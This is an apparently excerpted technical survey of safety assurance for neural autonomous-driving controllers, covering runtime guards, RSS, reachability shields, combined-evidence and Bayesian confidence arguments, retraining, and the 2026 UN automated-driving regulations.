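Combining monitors is riskier when the assumptions they check can fail for the same reason. If a proof needs either the camera or the radar to work, and heavy spray blinds both at once, a formula that treats the failures as independent greatly understates the risk. It would also understate the risk for a simulator and a controller trained on the same recordings. Ruchkin's team assumes a form of independence and warns about shared causes, but leaves other kinds of dependence for later work.

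A monitor can also be wrong in new conditions, because its calibration depends on recorded data, as the perception limits do. And it checks only the assumptions that someone has listed. If nobody listed the assumption that the road is free of deep water, every monitor may report high confidence as the car drives into a flood.

A correct warning still has to arrive early enough for a backup controller, an emergency manoeuvre or a person to prevent the crash. At full speed, the F1/10 car covered 0.3 metres, the distance it was supposed to keep from the wall, in an eighth of a second. Its controller steered only ten times a second, so a warning at that distance would have left time for at most one correction.

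## Guards that can override the neural controller

A guard sits between the neural controller and the car. It checks each action the network outputs and replaces any that fail before they reach the brakes or steering. The developer then only has to prove that every action that passes the check leaves the car able to avoid a crash, and that a safe replacement always exists. This proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds whatever the network's size and remains valid when the network is retrained.

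*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper. Simplex pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simple, verifiable one that takes over when danger is near.

### One control cycle

A train makes an easy example because it can only speed up or slow down. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a guard for a train that has to stop before a point e on the track. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. At position x and speed v, the guard allows it to accelerate only if

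x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The second and third terms together are the distance the train covers before the next decision. The last term is its stopping distance from the speed it will have reached by then.

Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second, A and B are both 1 metre per second squared, T is 1 second, and the stopping point is 230 metres ahead. The sensors report the speed and position, and the network proposes to accelerate. The guard calculates that the train would cover 20.5 metres in the next second and then need 220.5 metres to stop, or 241 metres in total. That is too far, so the guard brakes instead. A second later the train is travelling at 19 metres per second with 210.5 metres left, and the cycle repeats. If the network keeps proposing to accelerate, the guard overrules it for six seconds, until the train has slowed to 14 metres per second and has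 enough room.

The proof relies on the invariant that the distance left is at least v²/(2B), the distance the train needs to stop from speed v with braking deceleration B. Braking preserves this condition, and the guard allows acceleration only if the condition will still be true at the next decision. As with the highway shield from Prebet's team, the proof holds whatever the network outputs. It assumes that the brakes work as specified, that the measurements are correct, and that the guard's decision is final.

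Some systems do not give the guard the final decision. In a simulated encounter in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a guard based on safe distances requested braking while animals crossed the road. The software treated the request as one proposal among several and chose the original plan, which had a higher score. The car braked too late to avoid the animals. In another encounter, a guard that monitored the network's uncertainty was set to act only after three warnings in a row. The warnings stopped before the guard could act, and the car hit a pedestrian.

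### Switching to a backup

The simplest way for a guard to override the neural controller is to brake the car to a full stop. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, an end-to-end research network. Their guard finds obstacles in lidar scans using a geometric method with no trained parts. The method provably detects every obstacle above a minimum height, but that height rises with distance, which limits how fast the car may drive. For example, if the method can guarantee detection of a loose tyre only within 40 metres, the guard takes a second to respond, and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car has to stay below about 56 km/h. The proof covers only stationary obstacles and assumes that the lidar is working.

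To imitate a network that overlooks an obstacle, the team recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in place. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the guard and in none with it. The team then put the obstacle in the next lane, where it was harmless. The car finished all ten runs without the guard but only one with it, because the guard had no information about lanes and usually triggered an emergency stop.

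The guarded car finished seven of the ten runs when the guard also received the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. Using that estimate makes the guard depend on a learned component again. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guard still protects against missed obstacles if lane detection is correct and independent of obstacle detection. They consider the two independent in TransFuser++, but a single trained network produces both from the same sensor data, so one error could affect both.

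Another way to avoid needless stops is to send the planner the reason its proposal failed and have it generate another. The guard then brakes only if the second proposal also fails. In a separate simulation with a planner that, unlike TransFuser++, could accept this feedback, the car finished 29 of 39 runs despite an overlooked obstacle in its lane.

### Correcting as little as possible

A full stop is often a much bigger change than safety requires. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that stays as close to the network's command as its rules allow. The command consists of a number u between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle) and a steering value s. Four rules set upper limits on u, for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. A fifth limits s so that the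 car doesn't turn too sharply for its speed. If the network proposes u = 0.6 and the red-light rule limits u to −0.3, the guard sends −0.3 and leaves the steering unchanged.

The team attached this guard to TFv6, a recent end-to-end network, and tested it in CARLA on 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair had the same road and hazard, but one used familiar objects and the other unfamiliar ones.

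| Share of routes | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects: completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Unfamiliar objects: completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar objects: hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Unfamiliar objects: hit a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Unfamiliar objects: hit part of the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |

The guard helped in unfamiliar scenes but slightly hindered driving in familiar ones. It can only slow the car down, so avoiding collisions caused delays. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more runs timed out. On a second benchmark, TFv6 completed 99.0% of routes alone and 94.8% with the guard. The completion rates for TFv6 alone on the paired routes come from a public leaderboard, so small differences could be due to how the two sets of runs were set up.

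This guard halved pedestrian collisions. The limits it enforces come from physical formulas, but they protect the car only if the hazard appears in the guard's input, and most of that input comes from TFv6 itself. The main exception is radar, which lets the guard brake for any solid object on the planned path, whether or not the network recognises it. Patiño Idarraga's team shows a case in which TFv6 drove towards a painted wall as if it were open road, and the guard intervened.

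### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Many guards take their safe distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, published in 2017. The obstacle rule in the TFv6 guard uses a short version. If the car is travelling at speed v behind another at speed w, the gap has to be at least

v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + vδ,

where b and B are the braking rates of the two cars and δ is the delay before the first one brakes. The full RSS rule also allows for the car accelerating during the delay, which makes it the same as the condition in the highway proof.

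If the gap becomes too small, the car has to brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is large enough again. No car would run into the one ahead if every driver followed this rule and the assumed braking rates were right. RSS has similar rules for sideways distances and right of way.

An RSS check takes a few arithmetic operations, and people can read it and debate it, mostly over the braking rates. Suppose both cars are travelling at 108 km/h, and rain reduces the braking that the rear car can rely on from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, while the car ahead, with better tyres, might still brake at 8. With a one-second delay, the short formula's required gap grows from about 64 to 124 metres. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the rear car would have to slow down each time.

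### Checking at each step that a safe stop remains possible

A distance formula suits cars in a line, but junctions and lane changes vary too much for one formula. A guard can instead calculate at every step where the car could go. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a guard that calculates the reachable set for all permitted commands at once and keeps track of which command leads where. The guard also calculates everywhere that other road users could be if they obey the traffic rules. It then rules out every command that could put the car where another road user might be, and picks the remaining command closest to the network's proposal.

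Kochdumper and colleagues tested this in simulation on 2,000 traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark collection. The network alone collided in 10 of them, and the guarded network in none. The guarded car reached its goal in 1,925 scenarios, compared with 1,907 without the guard, so the guard did not make it overcautious. Choosing the correction took 43 milliseconds on average. If the scenarios were a random sample, zero collisions in 2,000 would show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 0.15%, but any stronger claim would have to rest on the proof and its assumptions.

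In these tests the guard checked only the next 0.8 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second covers 24 metres in that time but needs 90 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It could therefore pass every check and still be too close to a queue of traffic to stop. As one remedy, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest accepting only plans that consist of the next manoeuvre followed by a stop in a safe state. While the car carries out the manoeuvre, the guard searches for the next plan. If it doesn't find one in time, the car carries out the stop in its current plan. A car that starts with a valid plan therefore always has one, as long as other road users stay within the predicted areas.

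The team also tested its guard on a physical car, a small F1tenth racer like the one Ivanov's team drove through the hallway. The guard treated lidar points as obstacles instead of using a learned detector, and the team used recorded drives to set limits on the measurement and modelling errors. The network alone drove into an obstacle, but with the guard the car steered round it and reached its goal. The car's top speed was 0.5 metres per second, slower than walking, and each correction took 0.14 seconds on average. The test is good evidence that a small onboard computer can do the calculation, but a test with one obstacle provides little evidence about crash rates. Measured results from full-sized cars are scarce.

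In a harder test, a simulated drone flew through tunnels full of obstacles, and the guard changed the network's command at 5,078 of 5,760 steps (88%). A guard that intervenes so often largely determines how the vehicle moves, so tests of the network alone would reveal little about how the network and guard behave together. Some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, because the guard overestimates the space the vehicle could reach and considers only certain kinds of manoeuvre.

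### Trusting the network or the guard

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in safety assurance, argue that the traditional approach requires an almost complete understanding of every critical component. They consider this infeasible for learned components, so they want developers to trust those components as little as possible and protect the system with simpler ones. Bansal and colleagues call learned components "inherently unverifiable". That is too strong, given the proofs about small networks, but it fits the large end-to-end networks in today's production cars. Guan and colleagues found that most published work on end-to-end driving offers better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees, and they expect practical systems to need a way to constrain or monitor the planner on the road.

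Penalising dangerous actions in training is not enough to prevent them. Kochdumper and colleagues trained a network to fly a simulated drone along a path that led partly through a forbidden zone. The network still entered the zone, even though it was penalised for doing so in training. A network trained without the penalty stayed out when the guard was on.

But the guard needs correct information about the road, which usually comes from a learned perception system. Some tests bypass perception. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), for example, the safe-distance rule gets the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator, so the results don't account for perception errors. If a real car's guard uses the same camera network as the controller, neither can respond to a pedestrian the network misses.

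Supporters of guards reply that a guard can have its own sensors and simpler software. To prevent a collision, it has to detect that something solid is in the way but does not have to identify it, and radar or lidar can often do this without a neural network. This works less well for rules that depend on the meaning of a sign or signal, such as stopping at a red light. Radar and lidar cannot reliably detect the light's colour, so a guard for that rule will probably need a trained camera network as well.

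According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a car that brakes whenever any one of three sensors triggers it will brake unnecessarily about three times as often as one that relies on a single sensor. For decisions such as where the lane is, Mobileye instead proposes a primary system that makes a prediction, a "guardian" that checks whether it is valid, and a fallback system that supplies another prediction if it is not. The company's estimate of how much this reduces errors assumes that the three systems fail independently.

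A second objection is that stopping can be dangerous. In one of the TFv6 runs, the planner steered into the oncoming lane. The guard found no permitted way to continue, so it stopped the car. The benchmark counted this as a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road the car might be standing in front of oncoming traffic. Pulling over can also go wrong. In 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then dragged the person along as it tried to pull over.

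A guard cannot keep the car safe once every available action is too risky. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls such states "dangerous", and its guard then permits only the least risky action. A guard that allows no risk should keep the car out of these states if its model is right. One that allows a small risk so the car can keep moving may sometimes let the car enter them.

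The third objection is that a guard built for the worst case can make driving impractical, as the emergency stops for a harmless obstacle showed. Feng and colleagues try to solve this by letting the guard relax as it gathers measurements. Suppose the train's guard can at first rely on only half the braking in the earlier example. It then has to allow 400 metres instead of 200 to stop from 20 metres per second. If comparing the commanded acceleration with the measured one shows that the brakes are stronger than assumed, the guard can permit higher speeds. The guarantee becomes statistical because the measurements are noisy.

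This version of the guard assumes that the relation between command and acceleration stays the same. Measurements from a dry morning could make the guard's estimates overconfident once it starts to rain. Feng and colleagues have a version for a track whose slope varies from place to place, but it needs a known limit on how quickly the slope can change. Road friction can change within a metre at the edge of a patch of ice.

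### Production and announced vehicles

Waymo's software head told Axios that the company had found purely end-to-end designs not safe enough for a fleet as large as its own. Waymo has therefore added a separate validation layer in the car that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a backstop. Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based", so it is not a simple rule-based guard like the one on the train. Waymo also says in its earlier account that the model generating the car's paths produces signals for validating them. A gap in that model's training data could therefore affect both the path and the check.

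NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which Mercedes-Benz uses in the new CLA, combines an end-to-end neural driving system with what NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack". A diagram in a product brief by NVIDIA (2025) shows the end-to-end model producing one plan and a modular system of perception, prediction and planning producing a fallback plan. Safety guardrails determine which plan reaches the car's controls. The classical stack may still contain neural networks, since modular systems often use them for perception.

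The CLA's system is driver assistance, so a human must supervise it and is the final fallback. NVIDIA expected it to reach US roads by the end of 2026. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025, but that award also covers how well the car protects people in a crash, so it is weak evidence about the guard. Mercedes-Benz has announced an S-Class for future robotaxis that also combines end-to-end and classical systems, according to Soares's NVIDIA blog post, *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*.

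Mobileye builds RSS into its own products, and its *Compound AI* presents RSS as a set of core safety principles that the system does not have to learn. Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, treats the clear parts of the traffic code as invariants that its driving system must obey. For the many decisions the code leaves open, Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a system that proposes a broad set of possible behaviours and ranks them. Aurora doubts that any practical system will be purely end-to-end, even if its developer describes it that way.

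Wayve is one of the companies Aurora may have in mind. Shirouzu of Reuters reported in July 2026 that Wayve plans to deploy its end-to-end system in Stellantis robotaxis on Uber's network. "End-to-end" describes how the car chooses its actions, so Wayve could still add a separate check. Axios considers the dispute unsettled because rapid advances in AI might make the simpler design safe enough.

Waymo and NVIDIA describe their guards only in general terms. They don't publish the exact conditions a plan has to meet or a proof that those conditions are sufficient. They also don't say how often the guard intervenes or how many of its interventions are unnecessary.

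## How much confidence the combined evidence gives

A developer may have a verified guard, thousands of simulated drives and a record of road trials, and still have some doubt about each. Combining the three reduces the overall doubt only if they are unlikely to be wrong at the same time.

Suppose a proof and a set of simulations both support the claim that a car stays in its lane. Each has a 10% chance of being misleading, and the claim is true unless both are misleading. If these two possibilities are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

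Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a common cause, one error that makes both wrong together. To keep each total at 10%, each line of evidence must have a separate chance r of misleading for reasons of its own:

0.05 + 0.95r = 0.10, so r ≈ 0.053.

Both mislead if the common cause occurs, or if each goes wrong separately:

0.05 + 0.95r² ≈ 5.3%.

The doubt is now five times as large, although neither line of evidence has become worse. Adding a third, equally good line with the same common cause would lower the doubt only to 5.0%. Halving the probability of the common cause to 2.5%, while keeping the doubt in each line at 10%, would lower it to 3.1%.

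| Common cause | What it can mislead together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong requirement | Proofs and assertions | A formula for Rule 170 that doesn't make the car wait for a gap lets the same dangerous turn pass both checks |
| One sensor model | Proofs and simulations | A LiDAR model without reflections hides the same crashes from both |
| One source of training data | The network, a learned simulator and a learned guard | Pedestrians in the recordings never stop halfway across the road |
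| One team | Everything the team writes | Engineers who overlook floods leave them out of the requirements, the simulations and the track tests |

Road trials use real sensors, so a bad sensor model cannot distort their results, but a wrong requirement still can if the observers use it to judge the drives.

Using separate teams helps, but perhaps less than a developer would hope. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, cite research showing that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, for more than a century, even though physicists around the world checked one another's work.

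### Arguments with two legs

Engineers call an argument multi-legged when it has several separate lines of support. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used one for the software that shuts down the reactor. Bloomfield and Littlewood tried to work out how much confidence a second leg adds.

In their model, each leg has its own evidence and assumptions. One leg might be 4,603 tests of a shutdown system without a failure. If the tests are independent and represent real use, they give 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. (A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act.) A 1% chance that these assumptions are false roughly doubles the doubt, from 1% to 2%. In general, the doubt is at most

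α(1 − p) + p,

where α is the doubt that remains if the assumptions are true, and p is the chance that they are false. More testing reduces α but not p, so tests of the same kind soon add little.

A proof has different assumptions, for example that the formal specification says what the engineers meant. Suppose α and p are both 10% for the tests, which gives 81% confidence. The proof also has a 10% chance of false assumptions but is otherwise certain, so it gives 90%. With both legs, the doubt is at most

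P(both sets of assumptions are false) + α × P(only the proof's are false).

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from proof and tests together |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 98.1% |
| 5.3% (the common cause above) | 94.3% |
| 10% (they are always false together) | 90% |

In the last row, the tests add nothing to the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood find full independence hard to believe. An engineer who learns that the tests did not represent real use has reason to suspect the specification too.

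Evidence from one leg of the argument can also affect another. If a proof is meant to show that the software has no faults of a certain kind, a single test failure caused by such a fault refutes it. The tests must then support the safety claim alone, and after that failure, 99% confidence requires 6,635 successful demands instead of 4,603.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model of a testing leg and a verification leg. The tests depend on an oracle, which decides whether a test has passed. In a simulated drive, the oracle is an assertion. The verification depends on a specification, and an expert who doubts the specification also tends to doubt the oracle.

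In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. That is a large improvement, but simply multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. In another example, a successful verification made the expert less confident than the tests alone had:

| Evidence | Confidence that the system fails on at most one demand in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None yet | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
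| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The expert in this example is almost sure that the specification is correct, but believes that only about 1% of systems built to a correct specification are free of faults. Verification against a correct specification would therefore reject nearly all of them. Under the model's cautious assumption, every system passes verification against a wrong specification. A pass is then about 90 times as likely if the specification is wrong, so when a system passes, the expert's doubt about the specification rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert's doubt about the oracle also rises, which undermines the tests.

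Tests alone can also reduce confidence. In a third example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a broken oracle would also report no failures. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs behind the table may look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts hold them.

An assertion that passes on every simulated drive may be unable to fail. An engineer can check this by running it on a few drives that should make it fail.

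### Adding a clean driving record to earlier evidence

The formula for failure-free mileage ignores everything the developer knew before the first mile. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability based on earlier evidence, and updates it as new evidence arrives. In the simplest case, a proof supports a probability θ that a component has no fault, and otherwise the component fails with probability p in every mile. After n miles without a failure, the probability that it has no fault is

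θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

An assessor can rarely say how the remaining probability is spread over all possible failure rates. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior they can defend, then assumes the worst about the rest. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this method to automated vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

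They replace "no fault" with a very low target failure rate ε. This suits driving software, which, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out, relies on imperfect machine learning and cannot be expected to be fault-free. The assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets the target. If it doesn't, the worst case after a clean record is a failure rate just above p, the rate the developer wants to rule out. A much more dangerous car would probably have failed already. The confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

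θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

In the team's main example, p is the death rate for human drivers in the US, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundredth of that. The same formula gives the row for 50%.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The ordinary mileage formula gives 275 million miles, so a strong prior saves about three quarters of the driving and a weak one adds to it. But if there is a single death, the calculation with the 90% prior requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the ordinary method. This is because the prior allows for the possibility that a car meeting the target is almost perfect, with as little as one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would hardly ever have a fatal crash, so the crash is strong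 evidence that the car missed the target.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% in this example on simple guards rather than on a proof about a neural network. The guards use no machine learning, and engineers can verify them by conventional means.

The method also needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a guard that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by intervening needlessly and two by missing a danger. A log that records only "four errors" doesn't show how many dangers the guard missed. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to be cautious about such gaps can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

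### Whether a local bound can justify a prior

For a network that drives from camera images, a local bound provides almost no basis for a prior about the whole network. Let s be the share of real driving in which the input falls inside a proved set. The proof rules out errors only there, so on its own it bounds the error rate at 1 − s. If the sets are balls of radius 1/255 around recorded frames, s is practically zero even with a million such proofs, because a new frame almost never matches a recorded one that closely at every pixel.

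In *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) similarly object that nobody can list in advance all the inputs near which a network's answer should stay the same, and that researchers choose the size of the region around each input arbitrarily. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), who support using proofs in a prior, accept part of this objection. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, they want to derive a prior from the whole development process, including verification, but say that local robustness results are not enough on their own to justify claims about system safety.

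Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to get from local checks to a figure for the whole network. Their approach can be summarised as dividing the inputs into small cells, estimating the share of wrong answers in each, and weighting each cell by how often the system will meet it:

failure probability = Σ (frequency of cell i) × (share of errors in cell i).

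A cell that accounts for 1% of driving and has a 2% error rate adds 0.02 percentage points to the total error rate. Dong and colleagues estimate the share of errors in each cell because hardly any network is right for every small change to every input, so a yes-or-no answer would be of little use. The result is a statistical estimate rather than a proof, and it depends on knowing how often each cell occurs and what the correct answers are. Both are hard to establish for camera images on public roads.

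The highway networks are a better case, because their proofs cover every state the invariant allows. The prior is then roughly the chance that the requirement is right and the proof's assumptions hold on the road. Zhao and Salako's team would estimate this prior by asking how many similar systems with similar proofs turned out to have no safety faults after long use. No such track record seems to exist for neural driving controllers, so a figure of 90% would be mostly judgement.

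### A tested network beside a guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying two probabilities, pA and pB, is justified. Channel A is complex, and tests show that it fails on a share pA of demands. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails dangerously, however long it is used. The probability that it is imperfect is pB.

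The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, so it doesn't affect the chance that A fails on a particular demand. The probability that both fail is therefore at most

pA × pB.

If a driving network fails on one demand in 1,000 and its guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the two fail together on at most one demand in 100,000. Multiplying the failure rates of two imperfect systems is not valid, because a difficult situation such as low sun can make both fail.

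The result holds only if each channel can make the system safe on its own. Either channel can shut down a reactor, but a car's guard would have to stop the car safely without help from the network. The tests behind pA must also represent real driving. A valid proof about the guard does not make pB zero, because the specification may be wrong. The formula covers only failures to act. Littlewood and Rushby separately analyse false alarms, which for a car include braking hard for no reason on a motorway.

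Above all, the two channels must share as little as possible. For shared weaknesses, the two authors add a term C, which gives approximately

C + pA × pB.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for two well-separated channels, which doubles the figure in the example to two in 100,000. If the network and the guard instead use the same camera, and the camera fails to show the hazard on one demand in 10,000, the total is 11 in 100,000. Even a perfect guard would reduce that only to 10 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, in which a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data had no independent backup. The guard that relied on TransFuser++ for lane boundaries has a similar weakness.

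### What survives retraining

A developer who retrains the network has to measure pA again. The guard's pB stays the same as long as the guard and its requirements do not change.

When the weights change, a proof about the network itself no longer applies. The developer can run the verifier on the new weights, but the new proof may fail. Verification took two to four hours for the highway networks and 550 hours for the simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. The developer can also rerun every simulation with the same assertions.

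Road miles cannot be rerun with new software, and the formulas for clean mileage assume that the car does not change, so strictly speaking each new version must start again from zero. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks would collect only 32 million miles per version.

Throwing away all the earlier miles seems wasteful if the change was small. Zhao and Salako's team extended their method to carry some of this evidence over. The assessor states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the old version had the 90% prior and drove 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it was as safe as a human driver. The new version needs the following to reach the same level:

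| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, more driving by the old version would hardly have helped, because under the team's formula no amount of it could bring the requirement below about 160 million miles. Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles by the old version even increase the requirement. They make it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, and in the worst case the assessor's doubts allow, the new version is worse exactly when the old one was nearly perfect.

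If the developer can instead rerun the proofs and defend the 90% prior for the new version directly, 69 million miles driven by that version are enough, with no miles needed from the old version. In this example, being able to defend the prior after the update helps more than having the old driving record.

The value of φ is easier to defend when only the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that drives in the same city with the same software, first in winter and then in summer. Adverse situations make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, and they use these figures to motivate a φ of 90%. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. They leave software updates for later work.

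Weather statistics cannot show that a retrained network is no worse than the old one. Retraining changed nearly all the actions of the cruise-control controllers that Kresse's team tested, and a Waymo update introduced the school-bus fault. A developer can compare the old and new networks on the same recorded and simulated situations, but this will miss any fault that appears only in other situations.

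Another approach is to limit how much a new version drives at first. Salako and Muhammad describe research on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer releases a vehicle in stages. At each stage, the developer conservatively estimates how likely the fleet is to get through a limited period without a failure. Safe driving in that period then supports a prediction for a longer period at the next stage. This exposes fewer people to a new fault, though it doesn't restore the evidence from miles driven by the earlier version.

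### Numbers and reasons for doubt

Researchers disagree about how far a safety case should rely on such numbers. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argued in *Confidence* (2007) that a proper risk assessment requires a numerical measure of confidence in each claim. Bloomfield's later work with John Rushby gives numbers a smaller role. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires reasoning as close to deductive as possible, so that a claim follows if its supporting claims are true. Developers must also search actively for defeaters, which are specific reasons the argument might be wrong. They should accept a claim only when they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

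For the lane-keeping claim, one defeater might be "the LiDAR detects open space where there is a shiny wall". The developer has to refute it, change the system, or record it as a residual doubt that someone decides to accept. The 5% allowance for a common cause in the opening example covers such an error but doesn't identify it, so an engineer has nothing specific to investigate.

In Assurance 2.0, evidence is judged partly by how well it distinguishes a claim from its opposite. By that standard, easy drives are weak evidence, because a good network and a bad one would both pass. Confidence in the top claim can then be calculated by multiplying the confidence in each claim that rests directly on evidence. Twenty claims at 99% each give only 82%, and one weak claim lowers the result for the whole case. But Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed this approach, do not think confidence can be reduced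 to a single measurement, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that reports how many of the known doubts, or defeaters, the developer has resolved, for instance 18 out of 20. The score doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and a developer who thinks of few defeaters can easily resolve them all. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a different kind of AI system and found that practitioners have to set their own thresholds for how strong the evidence must be.

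Numerical methods depend on similar but less visible judgements. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses one operation to accumulate evidence from independent sources and another to average evidence from dependent ones, so someone has to decide whether the sources are independent before calculating. The arithmetic is most useful for comparing options, such as removing a common cause or adding a third line of evidence. It is less convincing as a final assessment, because nobody has measured the 5% that accounts for most of the 5.3%.

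*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. It proposes a written record for every doubt, including the reason for dismissing it and the assumptions behind that reason. For example, an engineer might dismiss a doubt about shiny walls because someone has covered the reflective surfaces in the test hallway. If the record includes this, a reviewer will know to reopen the question when the car moves to a different building.

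## What standards, regulators and developers accept

Approval rules for automated vehicles specify what a developer must document, who checks the documents and which tests an outsider may run, but the developer decides how to structure the safety argument. Simulation and physical driving appear in all the main rules, but no regulator seems to require a mathematical proof about how a car drives.

### The UN rules of June 2026

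On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted twice on the same rules for self-driving cars, because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, one vote was held under a 1958 agreement whose parties accept one another's vehicle approvals. More than half of its 62 parties took part, and they approved the rules unanimously. In the other vote, thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement that doesn't provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

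The two versions of the UN's rules on automated driving systems differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The version for the 1958 agreement, now UN Regulation No. 185, binds the countries that apply it. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template that each country may or may not turn into national law.

The binding version had not taken effect by early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do (at least 13 of the 62), the regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News estimated in June that it would take effect in roughly one month, which was too early for this version.

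| Part of the rules | What the manufacturer provides | What the authority or assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Reviews the case, including whether its scenarios cover foreseeable conditions |
| Safety management system | Processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life | Audits the processes |
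| Simulation | Results, and evidence that the simulation tools are credible | Assesses the tools and may run virtual tests |
| Track and road tests | Results from both | May run tests to confirm the manufacturer's results |
| In-service monitoring | Reports of significant safety events after launch | Uses the reports for continuing oversight |

An auditor of the safety management system might check whether the company has a procedure for investigating near misses and whether staff follow it. A company could pass that audit and still train a network that brakes too late, so any claim about the network has to rest on the evidence in the safety case. At a UN session in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the draft relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

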